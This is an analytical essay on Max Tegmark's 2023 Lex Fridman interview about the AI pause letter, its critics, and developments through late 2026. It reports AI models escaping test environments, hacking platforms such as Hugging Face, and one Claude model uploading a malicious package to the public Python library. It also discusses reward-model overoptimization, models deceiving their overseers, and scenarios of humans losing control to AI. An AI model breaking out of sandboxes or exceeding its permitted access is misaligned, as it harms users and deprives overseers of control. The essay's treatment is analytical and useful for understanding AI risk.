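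Tegmark was hopeful because people have beaten Moloch before. Villagers use gossip to punish liars and cheats, courts punish them among strangers, and treaties have limited the number of nuclear weapons. In his closest precedent, scientists in the 1970s halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. But most of those scientists worked at universities and had no shareholders, and the biotechnology industry barely existed.

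### China, and the choice of six months

Tegmark had two answers to the usual objection that China would use a pause to catch up. The first was that the Chinese government doesn't want to lose control either. He pointed out that it had jailed a scientist for crossing a line in human reproduction. This was almost certainly He Jiankui, who had edited the genes of twin girls. Tegmark told Nextgov in 2024 that no government has an incentive to build an AGI that takes away all its power.

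His second answer was that the pause would be short. He said the letter asked for six months partly to avoid this objection, since China could not catch up in that time. This was clever, but a pause too short to change who is ahead is probably also too short to do much for safety. The Future of Life Institute itself said that the measures in the letter would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that the pause would build the political will for them. If the measures took years, the laboratories would either resume before the measures were ready or extend the pause, and the objection about China would apply to an extended pause.

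Tegmark's answer to that would have to be the first one, about China's own interests. It is plausible but incomplete. The Chinese government surely doesn't want a machine it can't control, but the American government doesn't either, and American companies were racing anyway. The Chinese government would also have to believe that the next model might be uncontrollable and that the Americans had really stopped.

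### Regulators and open models

In the longer run, Tegmark wanted binding rules for everyone. He thought outside experts could work out sensible guardrails fairly quickly, and companies could then compete as hard as they liked within them. Company leaders would worry less if they knew their rivals had to follow the same rules. Such rules were hard to get because the technology moved faster than legislators, many of whom had no technical background, and because companies had lobbied to keep their models out of the European Union's AI Act.

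He also opposed releasing GPT-4 as open source, which would have let anyone download and modify it. He was a professor at MIT, which he called the cradle of the open-source movement, but he thought some things, such as instructions for making weapons, were too dangerous to publish. Companies were testing their models mainly for misinformation and help with cyberattacks. He thought those tests were worthwhile, but he worried more that a model could serve as a "bootloader", a simple program that starts a more powerful one.

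Several companies have since published models stronger than GPT-4, and people have not lost control of them. This is evidence against treating GPT-4 itself as too dangerous to release, but hardly against the general principle. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall it once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### Driving to Austin

Tegmark's second argument for stopping to think was that pursuing a single imperfect goal usually helps at first and does harm later. This argument doesn't depend on competition.

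He illustrated this with a drive to Austin, Texas, in which the driver picks a direction that is almost right and keeps going in a straight line. To use our own numbers, suppose that Austin is 2,700 kilometres away, roughly its distance from Boston, that the ground is flat and that the direction is off by five degrees. The driver gets closer to Austin for the first 2,690 kilometres, passes it at a distance of 235 kilometres, and then gets farther away. After about 5,380 kilometres the driver is as far from Austin as at the start, and after 10,000 kilometres the driver is about 7,300 kilometres away.

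A more accurate direction helps less than you might expect. With an error of one degree, the driver passes within 47 kilometres of Austin but still has to stop or turn at almost the same point. The record shows only progress for the first half of this journey.

Tegmark mentioned that a colleague had proved something like this mathematically. He was almost certainly referring to *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who is now a professor at MIT. In their model a person cares about several things, but the machine's goal includes only some of them, and all of them draw on the same limited resources. At first the machine may find improvements that take nothing away from the person. Once those run out, it can increase what its goal includes only by taking resources from what the goal leaves out. A news feed that maximises viewing time might begin by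 showing people more interesting articles and end by depriving them of sleep. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, the person eventually ends up worse off than before the machine started, and that the loss has no limit.

This happens only if the machine can keep optimising and the things it neglects can keep getting worse indefinitely. A weak system, or one that people switch off in time, may do only good. But the pattern also appears in experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models against an automatic grader and checked the results with a second grader that stood in for what people wanted. As the optimisation went on, the second grader's scores rose and then fell.

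Tegmark had not picked a favourite approach in 2021, but he now praised one remedy, Stuart Russell's idea of machines that are uncertain about their goals, because they would keep asking what people want.

Tegmark also applied the argument to economies. He had studied economics in Stockholm and thought that capitalism was very good at making things more efficient, but that companies chasing profit eventually damaged the environment and captured their own regulators. The sociologist Carrigan (2023), in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse*, complained that Tegmark avoided discussing capitalism in this interview and blamed a mythical monster instead. That is unfair to this part of the conversation, where Tegmark called capitalism closely analogous to a dangerous superintelligence. Carrigan's complaint about the word "Moloch" is stronger, because Tegmark used it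 for companies, social media and nuclear standoffs alike, and it does little to identify who profits from each or who could change the rules.

Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, tweeted his own proposal for "maximum truth-seeking" AI. Tegmark liked the emphasis on truth because he thought countries and political parties came to hate each other partly through believing different versions of events. His model was Metaculus, a website where people make predictions and earn a reputation for getting them right. AI could do the same on a much larger scale, and people on all sides might come to trust a system with a good enough record. This is an attractive way to settle factual disputes. But truth has the same defect as any other single goal for a superintelligence, since people care about many other things and a machine could always use more resources for its experiments.

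### How people might die out

As in 2018, Tegmark worried less about a machine that hated people than about one that harmed them while pursuing some other goal. He thought companies had already ignored the precautions safety researchers used to recommend. They had taught AI to write code, the first step towards improving itself, and connected it to the internet. Russell had also warned against letting AI learn how to manipulate people, and social media algorithms had been learning to do so for years. GPT-4 was only an "oracle" that answered questions, but OpenAI let other programs call it, so anybody could write a program that repeatedly queried it and acted on the answers. Such agents are now ordinary commercial products. Tegmark also expected progress to speed up well before AGI. If programmers were about to become five times faster, as Fridman's experience with coding assistants suggested,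 each new generation of software might take a fifth of the time.

In the same clip he told a story about Neanderthals who use advanced biotechnology to create *Homo sapiens*. They want a clever species that can fight off predators and improve the caves. One elder fears that the new species will replace them. The others call him a scaremonger and say that the newcomers will be kind to their creators, and that the babies are cute. Tegmark said GPT-4 was one of those babies. The story improves on his rhinoceros example from 2018 because the weaker species makes the stronger one and could in principle shape it. But Tegmark still assumes that the Neanderthals fail to do so, which is the point in dispute.

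In another, slower route, machines become better than people at every job. Tegmark said that groups nobody needs any longer have usually fared badly, as horses did after the car arrived. People whose work is valuable can bargain by threatening to withhold it, and they would lose that power. Unlike horses, people can vote and own property, but those rights hold because soldiers, police and officials uphold them. A government that could replace all three with machines would have much less reason to listen to anybody. This could happen even if the machines were obedient. The argument is stronger than the one about Neanderthals, at least for the claim that people would lose power, but concluding that they would go extinct takes a further step.

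Tegmark thought that people nobody needed might die out, and he shared Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that there was a large chance humanity would not survive. But he did not think the situation was hopeless, and he warned that people who convince themselves they can't survive will stop trying.

### Coding and journalism

Tegmark's most testable prediction was that machines, which had already replaced muscle power and then routine mental work, would now take over jobs people love. He named coding and journalism as jobs people might lose. He wanted engineers to automate the work nobody enjoys and leave people the rest, such as making art and looking after children.

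He gave no date, but early evidence exists for both occupations. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records of their pay and hours. The eleven occupations they studied included software developers and journalists. They found practically no effect on pay or hours up to the end of 2024, even though many of the workers were using chatbots.

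Young programmers in the United States have fared worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from the country's largest payroll company. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers kept their jobs. Higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic probably explain some of this. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of young workers still fell by about 13 per cent relative to that of others after the researchers allowed for changes that affected whole firms.

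These results are consistent with each other if companies first respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners. A study of people who already have jobs would mostly miss that change. The damage would also be slow to appear, since beginners who aren't hired today won't become senior programmers in the 2030s. Tegmark was right about the direction of change in coding, but by mid-2025 the losses were mostly among beginners.

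AI's effect on journalism is harder to judge because the industry was shrinking long before ChatGPT. According to the Pew Research Center, American newspapers cut their newsroom staff by more than half between 2008 and 2020, mainly because advertising had moved online. Further losses since 2023 would not by themselves show that AI was responsible.

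## Audience, criticism and events since April 2023

Tegmark expected company leaders to slow down only if the public pushed all of them at once, so he needed a large audience, and Fridman could offer one. Glasp's *Sam Altman* (2023), a summary from a video-summarising service, lists 6.2 million YouTube views for Fridman's interview with Altman, released on 25 March 2023, almost three weeks before Tegmark's. Glasp's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) lists 1.8 million for the Yudkowsky interview of 30 March. Glasp gives no date for either count, and videos collect views for years, so the counts are not a reliable way to compare the two audiences. They also don't show how many people watched Tegmark's interview.

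View counts leave out people who listened on a podcast app or saw only a clip, and they don't distinguish viewers who left early from those who stayed to the end. According to the outline on the Lex Fridman Podcast's website, the discussion of the letter began 31 minutes into an episode of more than two and a half hours, so someone who stopped after half an hour counts as a full view but missed the case for the pause.

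Even an exact audience count wouldn't show that anybody changed their mind. The business summary service getAbstract rated the Lex Fridman Podcast episode 9 out of 10. The AI risk campaigner Liron Shapira shared clips and thanked Tegmark for "moving the Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme (Shapira, 2023), but he already considered AI an emergency. The Pew Research Center found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, up from 38 per cent the previous December. In those months ChatGPT spread around the world and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the letter, let alone to one interview about it.

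A debate in Toronto that June measured persuasion more directly. Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. About two thirds of the audience agreed with Tegmark's side beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards. This was a single, self-selected audience, but the result suggests that his case was already popular and that hearing it alongside a good opponent did not make it more popular.

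### Objections to the letter

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Writing in *Time* in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and said states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. He considered a six-month pause better than nothing, but thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and that people would not get a second attempt if the first failed.

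Tegmark did not claim that six months would be enough. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether AI could help with the research. Yudkowsky feared that a machine cleverer than its overseers would deceive them. Tegmark replied in the episode with his proposal for machine-written safety proofs, which deals with deception but not with badly written specifications. He had no real answer on the length of the halt, and he later moved towards Yudkowsky's position.

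The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues. Within days, the four published a reply arguing that the letter focused on the wrong problems. They agreed with some of its proposals, including labelling synthetic media, but they thought talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from things companies were already doing, such as taking people's data, exploiting workers and concentrating power. They wanted laws that would require companies to document their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do.

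Tegmark could fairly say that he cared about present harms too. In 2021 he had told Fridman's listeners to worry about news feeds and autonomous weapons before worrying about a Terminator, and his institute mentioned discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers in its answers to questions about the letter. That does not settle whether worry about extinction crowds out worry about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Participants who read about AI as a threat to human existence became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. Legislators may be different, because they have limited time and must choose which bills to pass.

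At an MIT event in April 2023, Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He said an early version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. He added that the company was building things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter left out. The letter did quote OpenAI's statement that it might "at some point" be important to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and said that this point had arrived.

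Tegmark's institute had already suggested computation as a measure, and governments soon wrote rules based on it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The criticism about the missing threshold was therefore fair but minor. Altman's other point was stronger, because a limit on training does not restrict the programs that people build around an existing model, even though Tegmark had warned Fridman about those programs.

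### Andreessen and LeCun on the same podcast

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen appeared on Fridman's podcast in June 2023, shortly after publishing the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people write, own and control, and that expecting it to decide to kill us is a category error. He said it would not come alive any more than a toaster would. He also asked what observation could prove the pessimists wrong, and said that without one their position wasn't science.

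Tegmark had answered the toaster argument in 2018 with his dinner robot, which defends itself without feeling fear. Recent incidents make that answer more convincing, because people had to clean up after AI models whether or not the models wanted anything. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that AI models have broken out of their test environments and hacked platforms such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software.

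Andreessen's demand for a test is harder to meet. The incidents support the claim that AI can do serious damage nobody intended. But Tegmark's larger claim is that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence, and he did not tell Fridman what result would make him give that up. One side can always dismiss an experiment on a weaker system as harmless, while the other treats it as an early warning. Much of the case therefore rests on argument, though that isn't a reason to ignore the risk, since no one can run the decisive experiment safely.

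Andreessen also suspected the motives of people who ask for regulation. He borrowed an economist's story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers made money from the ban. The suspicion has some force here. A halt at the level of GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI from advancing while its competitors caught up, and one signatory, Elon Musk, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. But self-interested support for a halt doesn't make the sincere arguments for it wrong.

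LeCun appeared in March 2024 and made a more technical case. He did not believe that language models would reach human-level intelligence, because text contains too little information about the world. He put the training text of a large model at about 2 × 10^13 bytes. He estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, so a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours, has taken in roughly 10^15 bytes, or about fifty times as much. He also argued that errors accumulate. If each word has a 1 per cent chance of taking an answer off course, and the model can never recover, a 500-word answer has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying on course.

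The second argument is weaker now, because it assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and go back, and models routinely do this. Claude probably couldn't have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without that ability, although it had a proof checker to catch errors. The first argument is about machines that understand physical things, so a proof in number theory is little evidence for or against it. But a system that is poor at physical tasks could still speed up AI research, the threshold that worried Tegmark most.

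LeCun said that AI would improve gradually and that engineers would make it safer along the way, as they had with jet engines. He thought the urge to dominate came from evolution in social species, and a designer could leave it out. Tegmark agreed about evolution but had explained to Fridman why leaving the urge out isn't enough. They also disagree about whether there will be time to learn from accidents. Engineers made jet engines safe by studying crashes, and that method works only if people are still in charge after each accident.

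LeCun's strongest objection was political. He feared that a few companies would control the AI systems through which everyone gets their information, and he wanted open models to prevent this. Tegmark opposed releasing a model like GPT-4 openly, which leaves the strongest systems under those companies' control. He relied on regulators to restrain the companies, even though he had told Fridman that the companies were out-lobbying the regulators, a problem he did not resolve in the interview.

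### From a pause to a prohibition

No major laboratory announced a pause in 2023. Altman told the US Senate in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he presented this as the company's own schedule. Google said the same month that it was training Gemini. When it released the model in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Musk's xAI released its first chatbot in November.

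Tegmark nevertheless told *The Guardian* in September 2023 that the letter had had more impact than he expected, citing Senate hearings and the AI safety summit that Britain was about to host. By then Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had also signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The letter probably helped make such statements respectable, but the three executives' companies kept training AI systems despite its call for a halt.

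In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In a poll released with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI before it was proven safe, or ever.

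The new demand answers Yudkowsky's objection about time, because the ban has no end date. The ban might never end if the consensus has to include both LeCun and Yudkowsky. It also lets companies keep building useful AI, which makes it easier to support than a halt to all large training runs. But it is harder to enforce than the pause in the 2023 letter, because an inspector can measure the computation in a training run, but nobody knows beforehand which run will produce a superintelligence. To enforce the ban, a government would have to set a limit well below superintelligence, which would reopen the argument about where the limit should be.

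Tegmark's language has become more political since then. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026) reports an interview in October 2026 with the science communicator Brian Keating, in which Tegmark called superintelligent AI a new species because it could preserve and copy itself. He imagined robots that want to cover California with data centres. If people try to stop them from demolishing houses, the robots might treat them as an obstacle and call their response self-defence. He also asked why people should agree to stop being in charge of the Earth. This argument is a better basis for a prohibition than a forecast of extinction, because one can object to being ruled by machines without believing that they will kill anyone.

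Tegmark still blames the AI race more than the people in it. Zazoom Social News' *Max Tegmark lancia l’allarme sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) describes Musk and Altman as prisoners of the same race. His Future of Life Institute now campaigns under the slogan "Fighting for a human future", with a Pro-Human AI Declaration and a Pro-Human Assembly. Tegmark doesn't appear to have returned to Fridman's podcast, which had reached episode 492 by March 2026, according to Play Podcasts' list. In November he was a guest on the institute's own podcast, in the episode *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*.

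### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him explaining that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers someone would have to take to steal the model.

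| | Who stops | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | All laboratories | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Everyone | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | One company | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

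Anthropic had long since passed GPT-4 when it delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company's current models remain available. Anthropic also set its own safety standard, although the letter had called for outside experts to share that work.

The delay does involve practical changes, however. Rojas reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff off teams that make its models more capable and onto projects that include alignment. According to Gangwar, it will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. That wait addresses the feedback loop Tegmark described in 2018, though two weeks is a short interruption.

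Tegmark said in 2023 that no company could pause alone. Anthropic has now done so for a short time, but it might not pause for much longer than that, given Amodei's figures. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic alone paused for six months, it could therefore lose any lead over its American rivals and perhaps over the Chinese laboratories too. Amodei wants the other companies to slow down as well.
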